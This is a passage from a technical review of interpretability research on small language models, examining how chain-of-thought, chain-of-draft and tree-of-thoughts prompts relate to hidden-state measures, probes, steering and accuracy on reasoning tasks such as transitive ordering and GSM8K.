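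Singh interprets the low correlation for months as evidence that the model represents them as a cycle. But in random data with 12 items, the best of three directions would have a correlation of about 0.4 on average, so the result for months may reflect no order at all. Testing whether the months form a circle would be more informative. The directions for digits, months and sizes were also nearly at right angles to each other, which is evidence against a single direction for all kinds of order. Singh did not alter any of these directions to see whether the model's answers changed.

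Russin and colleagues measured answers instead, in 22 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, ten of which have 8 billion or fewer. The familiar orders included countries by population and animals by weight. Accuracy was higher for items six places apart than for adjacent items in 82 of the 110 combinations of model and topic. This is consistent with a model that represents the order as a line, but also with one that has learned facts about the extremes, such as that India has a very large population.

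### New orders in pretrained models

For new orders, the same models read ten comparisons, listed in random order, between 11 common first names and judged statements such as "Bob > Mary". When they answered directly, 15 of the 22 were less accurate at distance six than at distance one. Of the 18 models that beat chance on familiar orders, 15 became more accurate with distance on familiar orders and less accurate with distance on new ones. Three of the four excluded models have 3 billion parameters or fewer, so the evidence for the smallest models is limited.

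Russin and colleagues interpret the falling accuracy as a sign of chaining, but looking up stated comparisons would produce it too. A model with only induction heads would score 100% at distance one and guess at every other distance, so its accuracy would fall even though it never combines two facts. A steady decline from distance two to distance six would be better evidence of chaining.

Russin and colleagues had expected models to chain new comparisons because chaining takes less work than placing every item on a line. They acknowledge that this argument is weaker for a language model, which has to process every comparison in the prompt anyway. They suggest that a single pass through the layers may not allow enough consecutive steps to build the line, or that models rarely learn to do so in one pass.

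The evidence for chaining is stronger when the models write out their reasoning. Of the 19 models with usable data, 18 used more reasoning tokens for new orders than for familiar ones, and the number of tokens rose with distance. Russin and colleagues also counted the inferences in the replies of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. A question at distance d needs d − 1 inferences. For Ann and Dee, these are "Ann > Cal" and then "Ann > Dee". By 512 tokens, both models had made at least 90% of the required inferences at every distance.

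Yet chaining and placing items on a line can be two stages of the same reply, because some of these replies also write out the line. In one example about US states, Qwen3-32B joined the comparisons into longer and longer sequences, such as "Kansas > Oklahoma > Alabama > Indiana > New Jersey". Once a sequence includes both states in the question, the model can answer from which one comes first.

### When the context contradicts a familiar order

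The two strategies conflict if the prompt reverses an order that the model already knows, for example by stating that Florida has more people than Texas. Russin and colleagues told the models to use only the given comparisons. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic, direct answers were still more accurate when the comparisons matched reality than when they reversed it. With up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, accuracy on reversed orders rose by at least 10 points in 89 of the 110 combinations.

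Stored knowledge can also interfere with the written steps. In one reply, Qwen2.5-32B connected two correct sequences with "Texas > Kansas", which is true in reality but did not follow from the prompt. This led it to the wrong answer.

Russin and colleagues repeated their interventions on Qwen3-32B to look for separate mechanisms. Removing the rank direction lowered accuracy on familiar orders but not accuracy after reasoning. Switching off the 32 attention heads, out of 4,096, that attended most to the relevant comparisons lowered accuracy after reasoning but had little effect on familiar orders. Each result is based on 90 questions or fewer, and the model is four times the size of the largest small models covered here.

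The line also had less effect on answers in Qwen3-32B than in the networks trained from scratch. Reversing the rank direction reversed those networks' answers, but it only pushed Qwen3-32B's accuracy toward chance. Qwen3-32B probably has other information about familiar orders besides this direction.

### Asking a model to imagine a line

A prompt can also suggest a line directly. Geerts and colleagues asked language models about orders of 20 items and told them to imagine the items on either a number line or a circle. "Larger than" is not transitive on a circle, because going far enough around leads back to the start. The models could answer only "yes" or "no", so they could not write out any reasoning.

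The number-line prompt gave better results than the circle prompt in every model except the smallest, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. The advantage was largest when the order contradicted or shuffled real-world knowledge. Among the Gemma models, this advantage grew with model size when the order was contradictory. The exact set of models compared is unclear, because there are seven in the main text, including the 1-billion-parameter model, but nine in the appendix, where that model is missing.

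Geerts and colleagues conclude that the number-line prompt activates a suitable representation. But they did not examine the models' activations, and the circle prompt might do worse simply because it is confusing. Comparing hidden states under the two prompts would show whether the number-line prompt makes the items' positions more line-like.

### Order of mention and order of height

Anyone looking for a line in a model's hidden states has to rule out order of mention. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that language models track stated facts by the order in which they appear in the text. A question moves the hidden state toward the location for a position in that order, such as second, and the model retrieves the fact stated at that position. These locations are similar across texts, and changing them changes the model's answers.

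The question about Ann and Dee mentions people in order of height. A probe that seems to decode height from the hidden states might therefore only be decoding order of mention. Listing the comparisons in a random order, as Russin and colleagues did, would separate the two.

### What a CoT prompt should change

If a small model solves the problem by chaining, CoT should have its main effect while the model writes. The relation between Ann and Cal should become readable shortly before the model states it, and later tokens should depend on that statement. If the model represents the order as a line, everyone's position should already be readable at the end of the prompt. CoT might make the positions more distinct, but the model would not need the written steps to order them.

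| Measurement | If the model chains | If it uses a line |
|---|---|---|
| Direct accuracy from distance two upward | Falls | Rises |
| Reading each person's rank at the end of the prompt | Poor, with or without CoT | Good, with or without CoT |
| Reversing "Ann is taller than Cal" in the written steps | Often changes the answer | Rarely changes the answer |
| Swapping Ann and Dee along the rank direction | Has little effect on a CoT answer | Reverses the answer |

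None of the four studies made these internal measurements on a small pretrained model while it reasoned about a new order. The nearest evidence comes from arithmetic, where Kudo and colleagues found that intermediate values became readable a few tokens before the model wrote them. We would expect this pattern from chaining, but the arithmetic problems had no ordering that could form a line.

A model might also use CoT to *create* a line, as Qwen3-32B seemed to do in its reply about US states. Rank would then be hard to read at the end of the prompt but easy once the model had written the sorted list. However, a probe might pick up a person's place in the list instead of their rank. To check, a researcher could ask for the list from tallest to shortest in half the replies and from shortest to tallest in the other half. A probe that reads height should work equally well on both.

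## What is known about activations under chain-of-draft and tree-of-thoughts

No published study seems to have compared small models' activations under CoT, CoD and ToT on any task. Guo et al. gave all three prompts to the same models but compared only their replies. Yang et al. and Chen et al. recorded activations, but only under direct and CoT prompts.

Ghoshal and colleagues compared twelve prompt styles, but did not include chain-of-draft or tree-of-thoughts. They recorded activations from an early layer under the direct prompt and trained a small network to predict from them which styles would solve each coding problem. For the tuned Qwen model on HumanEval, choosing styles by these predictions gave 53.7% accuracy, well above chain-of-thought but slightly below the best single style (56.1%). The predictions did not beat the best single style in any of the eight settings tested, so the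 network may have learned only which styles work well on average.

### Fine-tuning on short and very short reasoning

The closest evidence on short reasoning comes from fine-tuning. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, 2026) trained the 1- and 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base models on GSM8K solutions in 14 styles. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The "short" solution calculates 48/2 = 24 and then 48 + 24 = 72, while the "very short" solution calculates the total in one step, as 48 + 48/2 = 72.

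To find out how hard each style is to learn, they limited how much of the model could change. They froze each weight matrix W₀ and trained only two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers. With one column in B and one row in A, training can adjust only 4,000. Prasad and colleagues tried 20 to 30 sizes of this add-on, called an adapter, to find the smallest that reached a target accuracy on the training problems. The target was 63% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 24.3% for the smaller one. They call this smallest size the intrinsic dimensionality of the style. The table gives it in millions of parameters, with the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved after full training.

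| Style | Average tokens | 4B, parameters needed | 4B, accuracy | 1B, parameters needed | 1B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 9 | 5,246.16 | 14.9 | 119.38 | 3.6 |
| Very short CoT | 43 | 532.81 | 44.6 | 31.45 | 9.0 |
| Short CoT | 94 | 3.92 | 59.0 | 1.03 | 18.0 |
| Unrestricted CoT | 222 | 2.05 | 67.5 | 7.34 | 20.4 |

In the larger model, very short CoT needed 136 times as many adapter parameters as short CoT to reach the target accuracy. This ratio doesn't measure how much harder very short CoT is to learn, because if accuracy levels off just below the target, gaining the last few points may take a far larger adapter. Direct answers reached the target only with the largest adapter, which had more parameters than the model itself.

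The ranking of the styles is more reliable. Across all 14 styles, those that needed fewer parameters tended to score higher on six sets of word problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the smaller one. The correlation hardly changed when Prasad and colleagues lowered the target. Solution length was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.24.

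Some of this correlation comes from styles that would be expected to fail. Two of the 14 contain no reasoning, and three insert irrelevant steps from other problems. Among the other nine, the correlation in the larger model is about 0.77. Some link between the two numbers is also to be expected, because a model that struggles to fit the training problems usually does badly on new ones.

### Why learnability is not activation

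Intrinsic dimensionality measures how much a model's weights must change before it can use a style well, but a prompt doesn't change the weights. The measure also gives one number for a whole training set, so it can't show how activations differ between replies, layers or tokens. It is unrelated to the effective dimension of hidden states, despite the similar name.

In another experiment, Prasad and colleagues replaced half of the short solutions with wrong ones in the same style, so the solutions no longer followed a consistent rule. The number of parameters needed rose from 3.92 million to 2,729.64 million, which shows how much the measure depends on the training data.

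Very short CoT also differs from chain-of-draft. A draft for Natalia's problem would probably include "48/2 = 24", while the very short solution leaves out the 24, so the model has to do both calculations before it writes 72. The missing intermediate result could explain the difficulty better than the low word count.

Another of their measures is closer to the effect of a prompt because it uses the model before any fine-tuning. When the 4-billion-parameter Gemma read the very short solutions, it was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 6.8 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.7 for short solutions and 1.8 for unrestricted ones. The higher uncertainty on shorter solutions fits Xu and colleagues' suspicion that models have seen few drafts in training, although terse text also has fewer of the easily predicted words that lower average uncertainty.

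On puzzles about number sequences, rotating cubes and counting rectangles, direct answers needed the fewest parameters of the four styles tested and gave the best results, so writing less is not always harder to learn.

### Steering toward fewer, longer steps

Ouyang, Lin and Kim (2026), in *DenseSteer*, changed activations directly to make small models reason in fewer steps. They define reasoning density as

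density = number of tokens / number of steps

and count a new step at every blank line. A solution of 120 tokens in six steps has a density of 20. Removing three of the blank lines would raise it to 40 without changing a word. Chain-of-draft does the opposite, because it shortens each step. A 40-token draft in five steps has a density of only 8.

The steering direction comes from a model's own solutions to 50 GSM8K problems, which GPT-5.1 rewrote in fewer steps. It is the average, over all the problems, of the hidden state at the end of the rewrite minus the hidden state at the end of the original. Steering was applied to one layer at every generated token. The table compares the steered models with ordinary CoT and with a prompt that asked for the dense style.

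| Model | GSM8K, CoT | GSM8K, steered | GSM8K, dense prompt | MATH-500, CoT | MATH-500, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.1 | 44.8 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.1 | 65.1 | 42.4 | 40.0 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.0 | 79.7 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6 | 84.8 | 20.0 | 63.0 | 64.6 |

The gains from steering are small. Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.2 points on GSM8K, or about 16 of 1,319 questions, and both Llama models got worse on MATH-500. Steering had a clearer effect on the form of the replies. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering at layer 17 reduced both the number of steps and the total length, while steering at layer 35 increased them. Some direction in the middle layers therefore influences how the model divides its reasoning into steps.

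It is less certain whether density itself improves accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues also built directions from random paraphrases, from solutions with steps merged at random, and from compact solutions that were wrong. All three raised accuracy slightly, though less than the main method, which gained only 1.2 points. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The researchers saw their largest gain on LogiQA, where accuracy rose from 44% to 58%. They see this as a sign that dense reasoning also helps with logic. However, the best coefficient was −4, which pushes the hidden states away from the dense direction. This is evidence against their explanation unless the replies still became denser.

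The dense prompt failed because the models often skipped the reasoning and gave only an answer. *The Density of Thought* (2026) reports a milder drop with Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60% to 50% under a prompt for compact, symbolic notation. The difference is only six answers out of 60, but Xu and colleagues found a larger loss for the same model under CoD. If a small model skips reasoning steps when asked for brevity, its activations under CoD may resemble those under direct prompting for that reason alone.

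### Other meanings of concise reasoning

*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes a method that shortens reasoning by steering a model away from reflecting or changing approach and toward steps that carry out the work. Ouyang and colleagues tried SEAL, a method of this kind, on Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on GSM8K and fell by 1.8 points on MATH-500, perhaps because this model doesn't normally write the long, self-correcting reasoning that SEAL was designed to trim.

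A steering direction from any of these methods could help describe CoD. For example, a researcher could record hidden states under CoT and CoD and measure how far they differ along DenseSteer's direction. If CoD only shortens the wording, the states might barely shift along that direction, or shift the opposite way.

Hidden states depend on style as well as content, so they almost certainly differ between CoT and CoD. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish a model's own reasoning from the same content in another style. The probes' accuracy rose sharply after the first attention layer and stayed high. A useful control for CoD would be to rewrite a CoT reply as a terse draft that states exactly the same conclusions. Any difference in hidden states between that draft and one the model wrote itself would come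 from the choice of steps, not the terse style.

### Why tree-of-thoughts has no single activation record

The small search for Ann and Dee produced nine separate sequences of hidden states, one for each call, and larger searches produce more. Suppose a search runs for three levels, keeps the best two partial solutions at each level, and requests three next steps for each. If the model lists the three steps in one call and rates each step in a separate call, the search takes 4 calls at the first level, 8 at the second, 8 at the third and one for the answer. In total, the search makes 21 calls and proposes 15 steps, and only three of those steps are on the path to the answer.

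Averaging over all 21 calls would mix different tasks. A rating call reads a proposal and writes a word such as "sure", and a CoT reply has no equivalent step. Sharon also distinguishes rating a partial solution from testing whether it is complete, and some searches use a third kind of prompt for that test.

If an analysis leaves out the branches that tree-of-thoughts discards, the remaining steps are the ones the model rated highly, so they are probably better than average. Any difference between their activations and those of chain-of-thought steps could come from this selection rather than from the tree-of-thoughts prompt.

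Hidden states also depend on how the search requests proposals. If the model lists three proposals in one reply, the hidden states of the third can draw on the first two, which isn't possible when the program samples each proposal in a separate call. Sharon also describes searches in which an outside checker removes invalid steps. With a checker, ToT could improve accuracy even if the model's activations were no better suited to the problem.

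### Choosing what to compare

Tree-of-thoughts is simplest to compare with chain-of-thought and chain-of-draft at the final model call, by supplying the words "The answer is" and reading the hidden state at "is". The search can affect this state only through the text it passes to that call. If that text were identical to the text of a chain-of-thought run, the hidden states would be identical, however many branches the program had discarded.

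Other comparisons need other parts of the search. The table gives some reasonable choices for the problem about Ann and Dee.

| Aim | Hidden states to compare | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Find the effect of the search on the answer | At "The answer is" in the final ToT call and in the CoT and CoD replies | Put the surviving steps after the CoT instruction |
| Compare individual steps | After "Ann is taller than Cal", or "Ann > Cal" in a draft | Choose CoT steps from several samples, using the same ratings |
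| Compare kept and discarded steps | At the end of every proposal made from the same partial solution | Compare proposals of equal length |
| Study the ratings | Just before "sure" or "impossible", in rating calls only | Include false proposals with the same words, such as "Cal is taller than Ann" |

A single prompt that asks for several branches avoids most of these difficulties, but its results apply only to that kind of prompt.

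Each question should count as one observation in the statistics. The 21 calls in the example share the same names and facts, so they are not independent. A search that backtracks after a failure also makes more calls on hard questions, so those questions would dominate an average over all calls. Averaging within each question first prevents this.

### Hidden states as a guide to a branching search

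In *ThoughtProbe*, Wang and Xu (2025) replaced the rating prompts in a search with a probe on the model's activations. They tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters. They trained the probe to distinguish correct step-by-step solutions from bare answers, which GPT-4o identified among ten replies collected for each training question.

The prompt contained only the question, with no instruction to reason. The search then worked as follows:

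1. The model starts ten replies, one with each of the ten most probable first tokens.
2. The probe scores the activations at the last token of each reply, and the program keeps the three with the highest scores.
3. The model continues the kept replies in several ways for 20 tokens, and the program again keeps the best. It does this twice.
4. The model finishes every remaining branch. The program adds up the scores of all branches with the same answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

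If two branches that answer 12 score 2.0 and 1.5, their total of 3.5 beats a single branch that answers 9 and scores 3.0. Each branch is one text with an unbroken sequence of hidden states, which makes this search easier to study than one with separate rating calls.

The table gives percentages for GSM8K. The last three columns use the branches that ThoughtProbe produced.

| Model | CoT | ToT | ThoughtProbe | Most common answer | Highest-scoring branch | Correct answer in any branch |
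|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.2 | 33.8 | 38.2 | 39.2 | 27.8 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.9 | 18.7 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 11.5 | 79.7 |
| Phi-1.5 | 7.2 | 29.6 | 37.4 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 84.3 |

ThoughtProbe beat ToT by 2 to 8 points. The paper's text reports a 14-point lead over the strongest alternative on Mistral-7B, but that lead is over CoT, and ToT did better than CoT.

The probe was poor at recognising correct answers, which is understandable because it had learned to separate worked solutions from bare answers, not right solutions from wrong ones. At least one branch was right on about 80% to 85% of the questions, but choosing the highest-scoring branch gave the right answer on only 12% to 28%. Taking the most common answer, which ignores the scores, worked about as well as choosing the answer with the highest total score. Wang and Xu found that correct solutions scored higher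 on average than incorrect ones, but the difference was evidently too small to pick out the right branch reliably.

The probe may be more useful for deciding which branches to continue. When Wang and Xu used the three layers where it worked worst, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell to 13.8%, close to its 11.9% without search. But a bad probe could select bad branches more often than chance, so a search that keeps branches at random would be a fairer baseline.

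There is little evidence that the method would help with transitivity. Wang and Xu did not test ordering problems. On Coin Flip, which also requires combining several facts, the three models scored 55% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same probe, trained only on GSM8K, guided the search on every task.

*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) describes a related method that also changes the hidden states during the search, by adding steering vectors meant to move the model toward a solution. Neither method measures how a ToT prompt affects activations, but a study of those effects could use a probe. For the question about Ann and Dee, a researcher could train the probe to distinguish valid from invalid deductions in CoT replies, then test it on drafts and ToT proposals. If the probe worked on "Ann is taller than Cal"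 but failed on "Ann > Cal", it would have learned the wording of CoT instead of the validity of the step.

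## Whether internal measures track accuracy

Wang and Xu's probe scored correct solutions higher on average, yet its top-scoring branch was usually wrong. So a measure can be related to accuracy in one sense and fail in another. Researchers who say that a measure tracks accuracy may be comparing any of four things:

- Questions. With one model and one prompt, does the model answer correctly more often when the measure is high?
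- Prompts. With one model and the same questions, do prompts with a higher average value produce more correct answers?
- Training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Do the measure and accuracy rise together as training goes on?
- Models. Do more accurate models have higher values?

Comparisons across prompts are the most relevant to prompting strategies, but also the rarest. Prasad and colleagues' intrinsic dimensionality ranks reasoning styles by accuracy, but it describes fine-tuning rather than activations.

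### How a relationship can reverse

Suppose a model answers the same questions, half of them easy and half hard, under a direct prompt and a CoT prompt.

| Prompt | Questions | Average measure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Easy | 2 | 60% |
| Direct | Hard | 4 | 20% |
| CoT | Easy | 5 | 90% |
| CoT | Hard | 7 | 50% |

The direct prompt averages 3 on the measure and 40% on accuracy, while the CoT prompt averages 6 and 70%, so the measure rises with accuracy across prompts. But within each prompt, the model gets questions with higher values wrong more often. Pooling all four rows gives a correlation of 0.06, which hides both relationships.

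Reply length could relate to accuracy in opposite ways, depending on whether prompts or individual answers are being compared. CoT makes replies longer and more accurate, but hard questions also make replies longer and are less often answered correctly. Longer replies would therefore be a good sign when choosing between prompts, but a bad sign when deciding which answers to trust.

### Predicting success before the first token

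In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict whether CoT reasoning would succeed. The probe read the hidden state of the last prompt token. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of maths problems, with 10,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions for each model and dataset. The model had answered half of the questions correctly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

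The baseline was a classifier trained on the output of BERT, an older and much smaller language model that processed only the text of the prompt. The table shows the percentage of test questions for which each classifier correctly predicted success or failure.

| Dataset | Llama, text only | Llama, hidden state | Mistral, text only | Mistral, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 53.5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
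| Olympiad problems | 69.1 | 76.4 | 68.8 | 71.8 |
| Chinese school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 65.5 | 67.1 |

Probes on the hidden states were more accurate than BERT in all six cases, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. But much of the signal is in the wording of the question. On the Olympiad problems, Llama's probe beat guessing by 26 points, and BERT beat it by 19. With 1,000 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest leads could be due to chance. Afzal and colleagues also trained a probe on every layer and seem to report the one with the best test accuracy, which would favour the hidden states slightly.

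The probe may partly be predicting which replies will be long. The researchers cut off each reply at 512 tokens, and Llama's replies to Olympiad problems averaged 402 tokens, so many probably ended before the model gave an answer. A classifier trained to predict only reply length would show how much this matters.

Predicting that CoT will succeed is also different from predicting that it will help, because the model may solve the problem without it. Llama solved 18% of the Olympiad problems in this sample without CoT, and it solved most of those with CoT too. To predict the benefit of CoT, one could train the probe only on questions that the model fails under direct prompting.

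A hidden state can predict success without containing the answer. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama's reasoning on 100 questions from each dataset and told it to answer immediately. Halfway through, it answered 37 questions correctly on AQuA, 22 on the Olympiad problems and 33 on the school exams. Just before the end, it answered 59, 33 and 47 correctly. On the Olympiad problems, the probe was as accurate before the first token as after the last, so the probe was probably detecting how hard the question was for the model.

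### Effective dimension and difficulty

Masoomi and colleagues used effective dimension to predict problem difficulty, which is related to accuracy but not the same thing. They took 43 of the easiest and 43 of the hardest problems in MATH-500 and collected three CoT replies to each from three Qwen2.5 models. Their version of effective dimension, which counts the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance, separated easy from hard problems with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the model.

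| Model | Dimension, easy | Dimension, hard | Correct, easy | Correct, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 133 | 186 | 64% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 127 | 206 | 85% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 155 | 285 | 96% | 48% |

Within each model, the dimension is higher on problems that the model gets wrong more often. But across the three models, the average dimension rises from 160 to 166 to 220 as average accuracy rises from 38% to 51% to 72%. Larger models have longer hidden-state vectors, which can vary in more directions, so the relationship across models may have little to do with reasoning.

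Reply length could explain part of the measure's gap between easy and hard problems. The measure already separated them in the first 20% of each reply, but 20% of a long reply is longer than 20% of a short one. Masoomi and colleagues do not report how well token count alone predicts difficulty.

A linear classifier trained on seven other features of the sequence of hidden states predicted correctness from the first 20% of a reply, with an AUROC of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for the three models, from smallest to largest. The features were computed after reducing each state to its position along 15 directions. They were the average position, the spread around it, the first and last positions, the average step from one token to the next, and the average and spread of the step lengths.

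Because the problems were either very easy or very hard, knowing the difficulty would already predict correctness well. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 124 of the 186 correct replies were to easy problems, and 67 of the 72 wrong replies were to hard ones. Predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one therefore gives an AUROC of

(124/186 + 67/72) / 2 = 0.80

The same calculation gives 0.78 for the smallest model and 0.84 for the middle one. The features scored 0.08 to 0.10 above this baseline in two models and below it in the third. Even with the whole reply, the middle model's AUROC was only 0.85. A test on problems of similar difficulty would show more clearly whether the features contain information about the quality of a particular solution.

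The features still tracked accuracy when the researchers used exactly 64 tokens of every reply, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. They also tracked it better than the model's uncertainty about its next tokens did. For complete replies from the largest model, the features had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.74 for the best of three uncertainty measures.

All of these results come from one CoT prompt. The paper also includes a short prompt, which tells the model to go with its instinct and write only the essential steps, and a long one that begins "Overthink this," but it reports no results for either. Running the same 86 problems with all three prompts would be a simple test of whether effective dimension tracks accuracy across prompts.

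### StALT in reasoning models

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, propose a measure called StALT, short for Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition. It combines how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next with how much it changes from one layer to the next:

move(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

change(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)‖

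For each token t, every layer l gets a weight proportional to e^change(t, l), and the weights add up to one. StALT is the weighted sum of the moves, averaged over the tokens of the reply.

Suppose a model has three layers, and at one token the changes are 2, 3 and 8 and the moves are 5, 6 and 10. The third layer gets 99% of the weight, so the result is about 9.96, almost the same as that layer's move of 10. Real models behave similarly. For Qwen3-4B, using only the layer with the largest change, instead of weighting all the layers, gave the same AUROC to four decimal places. StALT is therefore close to the average distance between neighbouring tokens' hidden states at the layer that changes most.

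The table shows how well StALT separated correct from wrong replies in Qwen3-4B, which wrote long reasoning before each answer, and in Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The token-count baseline ranks shorter replies as more likely to be correct. The token-probability baseline averages the probability of the most likely next token. All figures are AUROC, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

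| Dataset | Qwen, StALT | Qwen, token count | Qwen, token probability | Llama, StALT | Llama, token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MATH-500 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| GPQA | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and maths | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

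StALT clearly beat token count for Qwen on two of the five datasets. For Llama, StALT was close to guessing on all five, while token count worked well on most of them. Furuya and Tanimura take this as evidence that StALT detects a kind of internal reasoning that ordinary models lack. But Llama writes out reasoning under a CoT prompt and benefits from it, so a measure that fails on Llama is of limited use for studying prompting in small models.

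StALT still predicted correctness when Qwen3-4B's replies to MATH-500 were grouped by length. However, the groups were coarse, and the questions were not grouped by difficulty, so easy questions could have produced both higher StALT values and more correct answers.

### When StALT and accuracy diverge

Furuya and Tanimura also compared Qwen3-4B with and without its thinking mode, in which it writes long reasoning before answering. On 472 maths problems with whole-number answers, thinking mode raised both StALT and accuracy. On GPQA, it raised accuracy but lowered StALT, so the setting with the higher StALT was not always the more accurate one. The researchers suggest that GPQA replies contain many tokens spent on recalling facts, which lower the average.

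They then added half of a worked solution to the prompt, the full solution, or the full solution with the answer. Accuracy rose with each addition. The average StALT across all replies fell at first and then returned almost to its starting value, but it kept falling when correct and wrong replies were averaged separately.

The overall average of an internal measure can stay the same even when a prompt changes both accuracy and the averages for correct and wrong replies. Suppose correct replies average 10 on the measure, wrong replies average 6, and 40% of replies are correct. The overall average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. Suppose adding a worked solution to the prompt lowers the two averages to 8 and 4 but raises the share of correct replies to 90%. The overall average is still 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6. Someone who looked only at the overall average would conclude that the worked solution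 had no effect on the measure.

Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the written solution replaces some of the model's internal computation. This is plausible, since the model can copy steps it would otherwise have to work out. A low value could therefore mean either that the model is failing to reason or that it doesn't need to.

The comparison across checkpoints also gave mixed results. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on solutions to the same maths problems they used for testing, accuracy on those problems rose slightly while StALT fell steadily. Both accuracy and StALT fell on GPQA.

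### A network of attention heads

The small-world index describes a whole model, so it can't distinguish the model's correct replies from its incorrect ones. In a small-world network, a point's neighbours tend to be connected to each other, and any two points are only a few links apart. Neuroscientists have linked this organisation in brain activity to higher intelligence. In *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), Huang, Cao and colleagues looked for it among attention heads.

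They ran each model on 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a set of abstract problems with hidden rules, and recorded the query vectors of every head while the model wrote its answers. They averaged these vectors over each answer and measured how similarly each pair of heads varied from question to question. Linking the most similar 25% of pairs gives a network, for which they calculated

index = (C / C_random) × (E / E_random)

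C is clustering, which measures how often two heads linked to the same head are also linked to each other. E is efficiency, which is 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path between two heads, averaged over all pairs. The random values come from shuffled networks in which every head keeps its number of links. If C is 0.6 and E is 0.55 in the real network, and they are 0.4 and 0.60 in the shuffled networks, the index is (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.55 / 0.60) ≈ 1.38.

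Huang and colleagues compared the index with the probability the model assigned to each token of the correct answer. The table shows the results for the easier of two question levels, with the paper's loss figures converted into typical token probabilities.

| Model | Small-world index | Typical probability of a correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.82 | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.59 | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.38 | 91% |
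| Qwen3-4B | 1.22 | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 84% |

The two columns rank the models in the same order, and so does the number of parameters, apart from a tie at 8 billion. Six models are too few to tell whether the index adds any information about accuracy beyond model size.

The researchers found the same agreement across seven checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, which are all the same size. Over training, the index rose from 0.68 to 1.01 on the easier questions, and the typical probability of a correct token rose from 60% to 87%. But anything that increases steadily during training, including the number of training steps, would agree with performance just as well. A stronger test would compare models of the same size after the same amount of training.

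The measurements also look noisy. The first checkpoint's index had a standard deviation of 0.85 across three runs, which is more than twice the index's total rise during training if the paper gives both in the same units. All but the last checkpoint had an index below 1, so by this measure they were less small-world than the shuffled networks.

A high probability per token does not guarantee a correct answer. If each token has a probability of 87%, a 20-token answer as a whole has a probability of only about 6%. Huang and colleagues do not report how many DRE-Bench problems the models solved.

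Their pruning experiment, which set some of a model's weights to zero, comes closer to a causal test. They removed fewer weights from heads that were strongly linked within their own cluster of the network. With 70% of Llama-3-8B's weights removed, this method averaged 37.9% accuracy on seven general tasks. The best competing method for choosing how much to remove from each layer averaged 35.9%, and removing the same share everywhere averaged 27.6%. The links between heads therefore help identify which parts of the model to keep.

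This doesn't show that a higher index makes a model more accurate, because pruning also changes many other things. Some pruned models also have a higher index but lower accuracy than others. After a standard method removed half of the weights, Llama-3.2-3B had a slightly higher index than Qwen3-14B (0.84 against 0.80), but its accuracy on the general tasks was lower (45.5% against 57.1%).

### A measure from brain research on GPT-2

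*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) also borrows from neuroscience. Ugail and Howard recorded 128 hidden-state entries from GPT-2-medium, a 345-million-parameter model, at each of the 256 tokens in a reply. They treated each entry as a signal over time, like an electrode recording, and combined two properties of these signals.

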